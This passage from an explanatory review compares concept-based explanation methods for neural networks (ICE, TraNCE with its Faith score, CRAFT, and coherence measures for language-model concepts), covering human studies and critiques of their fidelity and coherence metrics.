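There is a catch in how they present the results. After removing duplicates, they had 53 concepts for the animal photographs. The pictures they show for each class come from the three most important concepts whose similarity score is above 0.8. High completeness is a property of all 53 concepts, while the reader sees the three that passed a test of coherence. (Kumar and Ahuja's later tests were also much less kind to ConceptSHAP's fidelity.)

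### ICE and the comparison of three reducers

Zhang and colleagues were the first of the three groups to compare several methods on both fidelity and readability using large collections of photographs. They kept ACE's aim of finding concepts without labels but replaced its segments with the activations at each position of the grid. Because the reducer can turn concept scores back into activations, they could measure what the explanation lost. The reducer also gives each position a graded score, whereas ACE only records whether a segment belongs to a concept.

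The fidelity comparison used two ResNet50 models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Clustering, PCA and NMF were fitted separately to every class, with 5 to 50 concepts in steps of five. PCA had the best fidelity by both label agreement and relative error. NMF was slightly worse, by a margin that grew with the number of concepts, and clustering was worst.

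The constraints on each reducer explain most of this order. PCA also has an advantage as concepts are added, because it keeps its existing directions and adds the next best one, while NMF has to compute a new set each time. Unlike PCA, NMF also cannot subtract the mean first.

To measure readability, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 157 people completed it. Each person saw explanations from one of three reducers for one of three combinations of network and images, making nine groups of about 17 people. Each question showed a photograph with one concept highlighted, beside five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five prototypes. The participant had to choose the concept that matched the highlighted one. The photograph came from the 10% of test images in which the concept was strongest, so that participants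 weren't asked to find, for example, a tail in a picture of a dog's head. Each participant answered five practice questions and 15 real ones.

These are the average shares of correct matches, where guessing would give 20%:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

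NMF beat PCA on all three networks (p < 0.001). It beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3, another standard classifier (p = 0.019), with p-values of 0.159 and 1.00 on the two ResNet50 networks. Clustering beat PCA on both ResNet50 networks but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that NMF's concepts are easier to interpret than PCA's and at least as easy as those from clustering.

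The other measures mostly showed no significant difference between the methods. Participants described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. Similarity differed significantly between reducers only for the birds, where it was 0.70 for NMF and clustering and 0.59 for PCA. Participants' confidence also differed only for the birds. Participants then rated the explanations on understanding, satisfaction, sufficient detail and completeness. Of the twelve resulting comparisons (four questions for each of three combinations), only satisfaction for the birds was significant. Each group had only 17 participants, so the study may have missed real differences.

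On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were right 37.8% of the time but reported an average confidence of 78.3%. People who saw NMF's concepts were right about twice as often and reported almost the same confidence, 77.7%. People couldn't tell that they were misreading the concepts, so asking them whether an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

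### Why PCA's directions are efficient but hard to read

Zhang and colleagues explain PCA's split result with a diagram in which one axis stands for "mouth" and the other for "eyes". They assume that only positive values along an axis carry meaning, because the network's activations can't be negative. PCA centres its directions on the average of the data instead of on zero, so one of them points towards negative values, where a reader has nothing to recognise.

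A small made-up example shows the effect. Suppose four image positions have these values for mouth and eyes: (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2). There is a strong mouth, a weak mouth, strong eyes and weak eyes. The best that each reducer can do leaves the following remainder, as a sum of squares:

| Number of concepts | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

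With one concept, PCA matches the data far better than NMF or k-means, because it subtracts the average, (1.5, 1.5), and the points differ mainly along the direction "mouth minus eyes". With two concepts, NMF matches the data as well as PCA does, and its concepts are "mouth" and "eyes". k-means finds the same two concepts but gives the strong and the weak mouth the same description, so it would need four clusters to match the data exactly.

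PCA's second concept is "mouth plus eyes". The strong mouth and the strong eyes tie for the highest score on it, so its prototypes would be a mixture of the two. The prototypes for PCA's first concept, "mouth minus eyes", all show mouths and look coherent, but a reader can't tell from them that eyes lower the score.

This account fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues only illustrated it with a diagram and didn't test it on real activations. It also assumes that mouths and eyes sometimes appear separately. If they always appeared together in the same proportions, nothing in the data would lead NMF to separate them either. Some of PCA's poor results may also come from the display, because ICE shows only the images with the highest scores. This suits NMF but hides the negative end of a PCA concept.

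### What the matching test establishes

Matching accuracy tests example coherence only indirectly. To match a highlighted region to the right row of prototypes, a person has to see both what the prototypes in that row share and how the row differs from the other four. ACE once found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts. Each set was coherent, but people would probably confuse the three in a matching task. Someone could also match correctly without finding a common theme, for example by matching a mouth to a concept that mixes mouths and eyes because one prototype looks similar.

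PCA's low scores therefore show that people struggled to recognise its concepts, but not why. The prototypes may have been mixed, too similar to those of other concepts, or badly highlighted. The gap is probably not exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which would tend to raise the average most in the groups where people were close to guessing.

The comparison supports treating fidelity and readability as separate requirements. PCA came first on fidelity and last on matching, so anyone who chose a reducer by fidelity alone would have picked the one that people found hardest to use. But the comparison doesn't support a strict trade-off between the two. NMF has slightly lower fidelity than PCA and much better matching, but it also has higher fidelity than clustering, with no sign of worse matching.

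Even this conclusion is limited, because Zhang and colleagues report fidelity for the two ResNet50 networks but not for Inception-V3, the only network where NMF's lead over clustering in matching was significant. Three reducers are also too few to establish a general relationship between the two criteria.

### Where the view stands now

The idea that an explanation needs both fidelity and coherence has spread widely. Fel and colleagues chose NMF for CRAFT partly because it was known to give concepts that people find meaningful. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) scores coherency, complexity and faithfulness separately, although its "coherency" means how well the top concepts express the content of the original image. The odd-one-out test is still in use. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) includes a five-image version in a study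 of 72 people. Not everyone measures both properties, however. Bhusal and colleagues altered NMF to improve its fidelity, but they list the lack of a human study among FACE's limitations and say that the effect of their change on readability is unknown.

*FaCT* shows that fidelity and coherence can change independently. Its study with 38 volunteers compares ratings of concepts shown only through example images with ratings of the same concepts when the relevant parts of each image were marked. Marking raised the ratings of concepts that had scored 2.5 or less out of 5 without it. The rating of one such concept, a curve, rose by 2.5 points. The marking changed neither the network nor the concepts, so any fidelity score would have stayed the same.

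The evidence for the trade-off is less consistent. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, for three image classifiers including ResNet50, PCA reconstructs activations best and NMF next, and calls NMF a promising middle ground between PCA and k-means. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) applies the three reducers to a classifier that represents objects in three dimensions, where the choice made little difference to predictions. With 20 concepts, accuracy was 99.39% for PCA, 99.36% for k-means and 99.25% for NMF. The researchers chose k-means, which also did best on their measures of sparsity and faithfulness. On the artificial images in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), classification from five PCA concepts was 57% accurate and the concepts' purity was 0.17, compared with 65% and 0.72 for k-means. Neither of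 these last two experiments measured fidelity as ICE did, but both are evidence against the idea that PCA's less readable concepts always give better predictions.

The clearest example of a trade comes from *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022), which kept ICE's reducer, NMF, but replaced its weighted sum with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. Average fidelity on bird photographs fell from 88.9% to 78.7%. In a test with 70 people, however, those who saw the tree correctly predicted which of four classes the network would choose 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those who saw the weighted sum (p = 0.02). Both versions extract concepts in the same way, so the gain probably came from a calculation that people could follow more easily, not from more coherent examples.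 The true loss of fidelity may also have been smaller than ten points, because the averages include tests with up to 14 classes and both versions did better with the four classes that people saw.

For sparse autoencoders, the trade-off now has a formal statement. Mencattini and colleagues argue that when only a fixed number of concepts may be active at once, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations better by giving single concepts several unrelated meanings. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) draws on this argument, and therefore treats interpretability as the main aim and accepts a modest loss of reconstruction to improve it. But *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that methods with similar reconstruction can also differ in readability. PCA and k-means were competitive with sparse autoencoders at reconstructing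 activations with few concepts, yet their concepts corresponded less well to categories that people had labelled. Both papers concern reconstruction, which is related to fidelity but, as FACE's results showed, does not always match it.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) repeated ICE's matching task with 58 people and three methods on ResNet50. MCD did better than ACE when the researchers revealed or removed concepts and watched the network's output, but people matched MCD's concepts correctly 34% of the time, compared with 58% for ACE. These results suggest a trade-off, although participants found more of MCD's concepts recognisable (62% against 50%, a difference that wasn't significant). The paper's own method, also called ConEx, came first on both the network tests and the matching task, where people were correct 72% of the time.

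In ConEx, a language model proposes features that distinguish a class, such as a yellow beak, and image-segmentation software finds them in the photographs. ConEx then looks for the direction in the activations that corresponds to each feature. People can recognise these concepts easily, partly because they began as descriptions in words. The method may avoid the trade-off for features that someone would think to name, but it would miss features that the network uses and nobody has a word for.

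## The case for counting coherence as part of faithfulness

Akpudo and colleagues also score explanations on both fidelity and coherence, but they count coherence as half of faithfulness rather than as a separate benefit to the reader. They worry that an explanation can match a network closely on average while its errors on individual images follow no pattern, and they think people shouldn't trust such an explanation.

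Akpudo and colleagues first argued for counting coherence as part of faithfulness in 2024 with CoherentICE, which adds a measure of "concept consistency" to ICE. They concluded that coherence gives a more reliable evaluation of faithfulness, and that accurate concepts are meaningful only when they are consistently accurate. Their 2025 method, TraNCE, uses a variational autoencoder as its reducer and introduces the Faith score, which combines the consistency measure with fidelity.

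### What an average error can hide

A surrogate can have high fidelity even when its scores don't rise and fall with the network's. Suppose a network gives four photographs scores of 10, 11, 10 and 11, and a surrogate gives them 10, 10, 11 and 11. The absolute differences add up to 2 and the network's scores to 42, so the relative error is about 0.05 and fidelity, taken as one minus the error, is 95%. Yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. A surrogate that gave every photograph 10.5 would have the same fidelity.

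Akpudo and colleagues themselves rely more on the known faults of percentage errors. Researchers often measure fidelity with the mean absolute percentage error, which divides the error on each item by the item's true value and then averages the results. Citing the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, they list four faults:

- It is unreliable when there is little data.
- It ignores items whose true value is zero, since dividing by zero is impossible.
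- It rewards wrong predictions that are too small. For positive values, a low prediction can't be more than 100% out, while a high one can be out by any amount.
- Outliers skew it. If the true values are 0.1 and 10 and the predictions are 0.3 and 10, the average percentage error is 100%, although only one score is wrong, and only by 0.2.

The formula in TraNCE avoids some of these problems because it divides the total error by the sum of the network's scores. This gives an error of 2% in the last example, and an occasional score of zero causes no problem.

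These faults are reasons to use a better error measure, but they don't show that an explanation needs a separate test of consistency. Even the inconsistency in the four-photograph example shows up in R-squared, which Akpudo and colleagues mention as another way of measuring fidelity. R-squared is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average, and −1 for the surrogate in the example.

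### TraNCE step by step

ICE and CRAFT rebuild activations by adding up multiples of concept vectors. Akpudo and colleagues think this is too simple for closely related classes, such as breeds of dog, where activation values depend on each other in more complicated ways. They also object that NMF starts from random values, so it gives different concepts on each run. A variational autoencoder can learn relationships that sums of fixed vectors can't reproduce, but it also starts from random values.

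For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Run photographs of the class through the network up to a late layer, arrange the activations in a table with one row per grid position, and rescale them.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the table. For ResNet50, the encoder narrows the 2,048 numbers at each position to 1,024, then 512, then 32 concept scores, and the decoder widens them again in the same steps.
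3. Set negative concept scores to zero and put the scores back in their places on the grid, which gives 32 concept maps.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and lay it over the photograph in colour.
5. Choose prototypes for each concept from the training images with a procedure called MMD-critic.
6. Multiply each concept's similarity to the image by its weight to get its contribution, and add up the contributions for the class.
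7. Rebuild the activations with the decoder, run the rest of the network on them, and compare the outputs with the network's own.

Step 4 omits ICE's highlighting threshold because Akpudo and colleagues consider any such threshold a source of human bias. Instead, they multiply each map by a Bessel function, which is smooth and wave-like, and colour the result red where the concept is strong, blue where it is moderate and dark grey where it is weak.

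The choice of MMD-critic in step 5 is more surprising. It looks for a small set of examples that represents a whole collection well. Written out, it maximises

2 × average similarity between the chosen examples and the collection
− average similarity among the chosen examples

The second term penalises examples that resemble each other, so the procedure favours variety. This makes sense for summarising a collection, but it is an odd way to choose images that are supposed to share a theme. Akpudo and colleagues also describe the chosen images as having high activations for the concept, which would make them more alike.

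The non-linear reducer also has a drawback. TraNCE still needs one vector per concept to calculate the weights in step 6, but an encoder with several non-linear layers has no single direction that produces a given concept score, so the vector can only approximate what the encoder does.

### Spectral coherence and the Faith score

Akpudo and colleagues call an explainer coherent if its prototypes for a class are "consistent with the distinguished regions of the image", presumably the regions that set the class apart. The formula they compute contains no prototypes, so it can test this only indirectly. It compares the network's outputs F with the surrogate's outputs F̂ at each frequency s:

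coherence(s) = |G_FF̂(s)|² ÷ (G_FF(s) × G_F̂F̂(s))

Frequency here means how quickly the outputs rise and fall along the sequence. The auto-spectra G_FF and G_F̂F̂ measure how strongly each set of outputs varies at a given frequency, and the cross-spectrum G_FF̂ measures how much the two sets vary together at that frequency.

Suppose we divide the outputs into three runs, and at some frequency the network's outputs vary with strengths of 2, 4 and 6. (The full calculation also uses the timing of the peaks, which this example leaves out.) If the surrogate's strengths are 1, 2 and 3, the cross-spectrum is the average of the products, (2 + 8 + 18)/3, or 28/3. The auto-spectra are the averages of the squares, 56/3 and 14/3. The factors of 3 cancel, so coherence is 28² ÷ (56 × 14), or 1. If the surrogate's strengths are instead 3, 2 and 1, the products sum to 20, and coherence falls to 400/784,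 or about 0.51.

The averaging over runs is essential because the ratio from a single run would always be 1, however different the two sets of outputs were. With several runs, it lies between 0 and 1, because the squared cross-spectrum can't exceed the product of the auto-spectra.

The formula gives one value for each frequency, whereas the published results give one percentage per class, so Akpudo and colleagues must have combined the values, probably by averaging them. The Faith score is then

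Faith = (fidelity + coherence) ÷ 2

They argue that fidelity and coherence, the two halves of the Faith score, make up for each other's weaknesses. A surrogate that halved every output would have perfect coherence but a fidelity of only 50%, so its Faith score would be 75%. The wrong scale lowers fidelity but doesn't affect coherence. For a surrogate like the one in the four-photograph example, coherence is meant to reflect the inconsistency that fidelity doesn't measure.

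### Scores for concepts and heat maps

The main comparison covers two dogs (Australian kelpie and Chihuahua) and two birds (macaw and eagle), on ResNet50 and InceptionV3, with 32 concepts per class. Akpudo and colleagues report these results for the kelpie. GradCAM and EigenCAM produce heat maps, and the other methods produce concepts.

| Method | ResNet50 fidelity | ResNet50 coherence | InceptionV3 fidelity | InceptionV3 coherence |
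|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 90.8% | 28.6% | 90.3% | 76.1% |
| EigenCAM | 56.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 89.1% |
| ACE | 91.1% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| ICE with NMF | 95.2% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| ICE with PCA | 97.4% | 99.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| TraNCE | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.6% | 99.8% |

The best evidence for counting coherence as part of faithfulness is the comparison of GradCAM with ACE on ResNet50. Fidelity is about 91% for both, but coherence is 28.6% for GradCAM and 98.8% for ACE. Anyone who looked only at fidelity would rate them as equals. EigenCAM on InceptionV3 shows the opposite pattern from GradCAM, with low fidelity and fairly high coherence.

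However, a heat map does not predict the class score. Akpudo and colleagues say they compared each heat-map method's activations with the network's class scores, and they concede that comparing TraNCE with such methods "may be futile". It is unclear what 90.8% fidelity means for a heat map, so it is also unclear what the low coherence adds.

Among the concept methods, no explanation combined high fidelity with low coherence. Every concept method had a coherence of at least 99.4% for every class on both networks, except ACE, which scored between 98.0% and 99.4%. Their fidelity varied much more, from 93.3% to 99.2%. Because coherence was nearly constant, adding it to fidelity hardly changes the order of the methods. In the eight comparisons (four classes on two networks), ranking the concept methods by Faith gives the same order as ranking them by fidelity, except that two ties disappear and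 TraNCE overtakes CRAFT once, by 0.1 points.

TraNCE had the highest Faith score in five of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.3 points. The paper's own results vary by much more than that. It reports TraNCE's Faith score for eagles on InceptionV3 as 96.7%, 98.6% and 99.6% in different places, perhaps because the figures come from different images or runs.

Akpudo and colleagues conclude from the higher coherence scores that concepts are "more consistent than accurate", but much of the difference probably comes from the squares in the coherence formula. Suppose a surrogate's outputs equal the network's plus random errors a tenth as large. Its fidelity would be about 90% and its coherence would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²), or 99%, so a coherence of 99% is no more impressive than a fidelity of 90%. ACE's scores on ResNet50 are close to these. With errors of 5%, coherence would be 99.75%,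 which is close to the results for ICE with NMF.

Some evidence suggests that coherence can add information about concept methods. For birdhouses on ResNet50, the paper reports a Faith score of 92.4 ± 7.2% for TraNCE. Where it also reports fidelity and coherence separately, the number after the ± is half the gap between them. If that holds here, fidelity was about 85% and coherence 99.6%. Random errors of 15% would have reduced coherence to about 98%, so part of the surrogate's error was probably systematic. For example, its outputs may all have been too low. This is useful to know because a systematic error is easier to correct than a random one.

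### Layers, duplicate concepts and distorted images

Akpudo and colleagues also tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 concepts at each of four layers. Adding concepts raised the Faith score only slightly, while moving to earlier layers lowered it. CoherentICE had likewise found that concepts improve at deeper layers. They attribute this to the features, which separate classes better as the network gets deeper. The surrogate may also contribute. At an earlier layer, any error in the rebuilt activations passes through more non-linear steps before the output, which could magnify it.

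An explanation can get a high Faith score even when more than half of its concepts are of little use to a reader. Akpudo and colleagues counted how many of the 32 concepts contrasted strongly with the others, using the standard deviation of the concept weights and a threshold of 0.5. Across nine classes and six networks, between 15 and 24 concepts contrasted strongly. They describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, and report that these did not affect the Faith score. For cassettes on ResNet50, only 15 concepts contrasted strongly, but the Faith score was 97.5%. For indigo buntings on ResNet18, a smaller network, 24 did and the score was 90.8%.

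Some prototypes were also ambiguous. TraNCE produced a "feathers" concept for both eagles and macaws, with prototypes from both classes, and the researchers asked which bird's feathers it represented. They suggest that such a concept may reflect how the network works even though people can't make sense of it. They also attribute TraNCE's bad scores on a class to the network, arguing that a network that classifies a class poorly will provide poor concepts. But both halves of the Faith score compare the surrogate with the network's outputs, not with the correct labels, so an explanation could in principle reproduce a bad classifier perfectly.

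For a sanity check, they distorted the images in three ways:

- Random noise, at three strengths, lowered the Faith score, the concept weights and the similarity between concepts and prototypes.
- Warping lowered the Faith score by less than 5%, but it could lead to ambiguous concepts and misplaced prototypes.
- Rotation by 45, 90 or 180 degrees changed little.

They conclude that TraNCE passes the check, but a fall in the Faith score on noisy images is not obviously the right result. A faithful explanation should reproduce whatever the network does with those images, including its mistakes. The warping test is informative because the Faith score barely changed when the prototypes went wrong. Kumar and Ahuja's check, which randomised parts of the explanation and left the images unchanged, is a more direct test of a faithfulness measure.

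### A rule for accepting and rejecting explanations

Akpudo and colleagues propose a decision for each combination of high and low scores:

| | High coherence | Low coherence |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | Accept as faithful | Reject |
| Low fidelity | Can accept, although imperfect | Reject |

They accept an imperfect explanation if it is consistent, because they think consistency increases trust even when fidelity is low. They would reject an inconsistent one however high its fidelity. They therefore use coherence alone to decide whether to accept an explanation, and fidelity only to decide whether to call it faithful. Whether this is the right priority depends on what a user needs the explanation for.

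The Faith score doesn't implement the rule. Suppose one explanation has a fidelity of 60% and a coherence of 100%, and another has a fidelity of 100% and a coherence of 60%. The first could pass the rule and the second would probably fail it, but both have a Faith score of 80%. Anyone applying the rule would need the two scores separately and would have to choose where "high" begins, since Akpudo and colleagues set no cut-offs.

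### Mistakes in the formula and the tables

Akpudo and colleagues average fidelity and coherence to get a Faith score, but the fidelity formula they print is the relative error. With that formula, a perfect explanation would score 0.5, and one with perfect coherence and an error of 100% would score 1. Their tables evidently use one minus the error instead.

They also wrongly state that the fidelity formula always gives a value between 0 and 1. A surrogate that tripled every output would have a relative error of 2, and so a fidelity of −100%. In their randomisation check, Kumar and Ahuja found an even larger average relative error, 181.7, for ConceptSHAP's surrogate when the concepts were random.

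Several table entries look like copying mistakes. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output, has the same three scores as ACE for Chihuahuas, macaws and eagles on ResNet50. Its kelpie scores match the Chihuahua scores of GradCAM++, another heat-map method. The scores for EigenCAM on InceptionV3 (56.7% fidelity, 89.1% coherence and 72.9% Faith) appear again on ResNet50 under DeepLift and GradientSHAP, so EigenCAM is a weak example of low fidelity with high coherence. Macaws and tiger cats have identical Faith scores on all six networks.

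Some Faith scores are not the average of the two numbers beside them. For LayerCAM on eagles, the paper gives 37.2%, but the average of 61.4% and 29.4% is 45.4%. For FullGrad on Chihuahuas, it gives 54.0%, but the average is 51.0%. For integrated gradients on Chihuahuas, it gives 95.8%, but the average is 85.8%, so this may be a typo. The text also gives a range of 15 to 21 contrasting concepts, but the table goes up to 24.

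Most of these mistakes concern heat maps and other methods that don't use concepts. The Faith scores in the comparison of concept methods are correct averages to within about a tenth of a point, so the comparison of TraNCE with ICE and CRAFT doesn't depend on the faulty entries. But the contrast between fidelity and coherence, which was the best evidence that fidelity alone isn't enough, depends on the heat-map results. Checking those results would require the original code. As of June 2026, Akpudo and colleagues had published no releases in their TraNCE repository and, on its front page, asked for patience while they cleaned it up.

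### Fidelity as a kind of coherence test

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, independently support connecting faithfulness and coherence, though they use "coherence" in a different sense. They start from psychological research on how people understand behaviour. A person who hears an explanation forms a mental model of what happened and uses it to predict what will happen next. The explanation succeeds if the mental model is coherent, meaning that nothing the system does later contradicts it. For example, someone who believes that a ball still exists under a cup will see nothing to contradict this when they lift the cup.

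They apply this to an example in which a network classifies a cat as a carnivore and the explanation names the concept "whiskers". A reader will probably assume that the whiskers in the photograph activated the concept, but the network may have responded to long blades of grass in the background. The reader's mental model will then fail on photographs that contain similar grass and no whiskers. The reader could be misled in this way even if all the prototypes showed cats with whiskers.

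On this account, nobody can prove that an explanation is coherent. People look for contradictions for as long as the stakes justify, and accept the explanation if they find none. Faithfulness helps, because an accurate description of the network is less likely to lead to contradictions, but Jacovi and colleagues don't consider it necessary for success.

They describe fidelity as "a direct adaptation of coherence". The surrogate stands in for the reader's mental model, and every input on which it doesn't match the network is a contradiction. They have reservations about the comparison because psychology provides no threshold for how many contradictions are too many, and because in studies of user trust, the presentation of an explanation and the accuracy of the underlying model often mattered more than fidelity. The connection is also weaker for a surrogate that imitates the network only near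 one input. A similar limit applies to TraNCE, whose surrogates each cover a single class.

This supports the general idea that an explanation should hold up across many cases, but not the Faith score in particular. Akpudo and colleagues say that fidelity leaves out coherence, so they add a second measure. Jacovi and colleagues treat fidelity as already a test of coherence, and would strengthen it by searching more widely for inputs on which the surrogate fails. They are also concerned with the predictions of a person reading the explanation, while neither half of the Faith score involves a person.

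### Reception of the Faith score

The Faith score doesn't seem to have caught on outside the group that proposed it. *FaCT* also measures the consistency of concepts, but with a score of its own. When Kumar and Ahuja compared earlier measures of faithfulness, they left the Faith score out. (Their notation for faithfulness, Faith(E; d, s), refers to something else.)

The objections to ICE's fidelity measure apply even more strongly to TraNCE, because the decoder that rebuilds its activations is itself a neural network. Adding coherence doesn't help, because both halves of the Faith score use the same surrogate. Random concept weights would therefore leave the Faith score unchanged, just as they left ICE's fidelity unchanged.

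## Do coherence scores measure whether the examples belong together?

The formula for spectral coherence doesn't use the prototypes, so replacing every prototype in a TraNCE explanation with a random photograph would leave its Faith score unchanged. Akpudo and colleagues still describe their coherence results as showing "prototype consistency", and they hope the Faith score will reduce the need for people to check concepts.

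Spectral coherence could still be a good measure of whether the surrogate's outputs rise and fall with the network's. A very small example shows how well it measures this.

### Four photographs in two segments

Suppose a network gives four photographs scores of 11, 9, 11 and 9, and we split the sequence into two segments of two. A segment of two numbers has only two frequencies. One is the sum of the numbers, which reflects their average level, and the other is the first number minus the second. If we remove the average, only the difference remains, and the formula becomes

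coherence = (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂)² ÷ [(d₁² + d₂²) × (e₁² + e₂²)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the network's differences in the two segments (both 2 here) and e₁ and e₂ are the surrogate's.

A surrogate that halves every score has differences of 1 and 1, so its coherence is 4² ÷ (8 × 2), or 1. Its errors add up to 20 and the network's scores to 40, so its fidelity is 50%. Another surrogate gives 11, 9, 9 and 11. Its errors add up to 4, so its fidelity is 90%. But its differences are 2 and −2, so the two products in the numerator cancel and its coherence is 0. The table adds more cases and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

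| Surrogate's scores | Fidelity | Coherence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 4.5; 5.5, 4.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 11, 9; 9, 11 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 11; 9, 11 | 80% | 1 | −1 |
| 11, 9; 9, 7 | 90% | 1 | 0.71 |
| 11, 7; 9, 9 (the row above, with two photographs swapped) | 90% | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The surrogate that gives 9, 11, 9 and 11 scores low exactly where the network scores high. Its coherence is still 1 because the formula squares the numerator. A perfect negative correlation between the two sets of outputs therefore gives the same coherence as a perfect positive one, although Akpudo and colleagues link high coherence to a positive correlation.

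The last two rows describe the same surrogate and the same four photographs, with the second and fourth swapped. Each photograph keeps its two scores, so fidelity stays at 90%, but coherence falls from 1 to 0.5. Photographs of Chihuahuas have no natural order, so we learn nothing about the explanation from this drop.

The number of segments matters too. The surrogate that gives 11, 9, 9 and 11 ranks the last two photographs the wrong way round, but if they were the only segment, its coherence would be (2 × −2)² ÷ (2² × 2²), or 1. More generally, two unrelated random sequences have an average coherence of about 1/K with K segments, which is 0.5 for two segments and 0.1 for ten. A published coherence is therefore hard to interpret without K. The derivation in the TraNCE paper averages over "an arbitrary index", which leaves K open. (The final formula there also has the network's own auto-spectrum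 in place of the cross-spectrum, although the steps leading up to it are right.)

Keeping the average in the data would also raise the score. For the surrogate with a coherence of 0, the sums are 20 in every segment, so coherence at frequency zero would be 1 and the mean over both frequencies would be 0.5.

### "More consistent than accurate"

The squares in the formula could explain part of the gap between coherence and fidelity that led Akpudo and colleagues to call concepts "more consistent than accurate". Another part could arise because coherence doesn't change when all of a surrogate's scores are rescaled or shifted by the same amount. If the scores are all 5% too low, for example, fidelity drops by 5 points and coherence stays the same. We would therefore expect coherence to be higher than fidelity for any reasonably good surrogate, whatever its concepts are like. This is an inference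 from the arithmetic, not a result from an experiment on TraNCE, but it means that the gap doesn't show that the concepts are more consistent than accurate.

In their own GradCAM results, fidelity is higher than coherence for all four classes on both networks, which contradicts their description of fidelity as a lower bound and coherence as an upper bound.

The score can still help separate systematic errors, which a simple correction such as doubling every output might remove, from random ones. But for photographs, ordinary correlation gives the same information, keeps the sign and doesn't depend on the order of the images. Spectral coherence makes more sense for data that come in a real sequence. Akpudo and colleagues suggest extending TraNCE to video, where low-frequency coherence could show whether the surrogate follows gradual changes and high-frequency coherence whether it follows sudden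 ones.

### Comparing the words that activate a concept

A measure of example coherence has to compare the examples. Li and colleagues do this for language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They borrowed the idea from topic modelling, where researchers check whether the words that a program has grouped into a topic belong together. For each concept, they:

1. run a large set of texts through the model and record how strongly each token activates the concept;
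2. keep the tokens with the highest activations;
3. remove the surrounding words one at a time, and keep those whose removal changes the activation most;
4. compute how similar the words they have kept are to each other, pair by pair.

They also examine the output side by making the concept strongly active and the other concepts inactive, then taking the tokens that the model gives the highest probability.

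They tried four formulas for the similarity of two words x and y:

UCI = log[(P(x, y) + ε) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]
UMass = log[(P(x, y) + ε) ÷ P(y)]
embedding distance = −‖e(x) − e(y)‖
embedding cosine = e(x) · e(y) ÷ (‖e(x)‖ × ‖e(y)‖)

P(x) is how often the word x occurs, P(x, y) is how often x and y occur together, and ε is a small number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The embedding e(x) is the list of numbers that represents x. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

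Suppose two words each occur in 1% of texts. If they are unrelated, they will occur together in about 0.01% of texts, and UCI will be about zero. If they occur together in 0.5% of texts, UCI will be the natural log of 50, about 3.9. UCI works badly for words used in place of each other. One concept was active on compass directions such as "north" and "eastern", which readers would group together. Embedding cosine ranked it first of 200 concepts, but UCI ranked it 172nd, largely because a text that mentions one direction often mentions no other.

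### Testing the measures themselves

Li and colleagues then tested their measures the way psychologists test a questionnaire, checking for reliability (whether repeating the measurement gives the same result) and validity (whether it measures what it is meant to). They used Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, and took 100 concepts from a sparse autoencoder and 100 from single neurons (individual numbers in a layer's activations). The texts came in ten batches of 256 passages.

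To pass the test, a measure's scores from two runs had to have a correlation of at least 0.9. The automatic interpretability score, which relies on descriptions from a language model (here GPT-4), failed, probably because GPT-4's answers are partly random.

They also required agreement between batches of text, measured by Cronbach's alpha:

α = J ÷ (J − 1) × (variance of the total − sum of the batches' variances) ÷ variance of the total

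where J is the number of batches and the total is a concept's score added up over all of them. With two batches that each have a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 4 if they agree perfectly and 2 if they are unrelated, so α is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. UCI and UMass both fell short of 0.9, and so did one measure of faithfulness. With the GPT-4 score, that made four measures that Li and colleagues dropped.

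To test validity, they asked three people to rate the readability of all 200 concepts from 1 to 5, separately for the input and output sides. The raters agreed well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. Kendall's τ is the share of concept pairs that two people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

Embedding cosine agreed closely with these ratings, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.70 on inputs and 0.80 on outputs. The GPT-4 score did about as well on inputs, at 0.67, but cost around a dollar per concept. Embedding distance, computed from the same embeddings as embedding cosine, had a correlation of only 0.26 on inputs but 0.76 on outputs. The formula used to compare embeddings can therefore determine whether a measure is useful.

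### Readable concepts and influential ones

Li and colleagues also measured how much each concept affects the model's output. One method removes the concept from the activations h by subtracting the part that lies along the concept vector v:

h′ = h − (v · h ÷ v · v) v

Another pushes the activations slightly along v. In either case they record what happens to the model's predictions or its training error.

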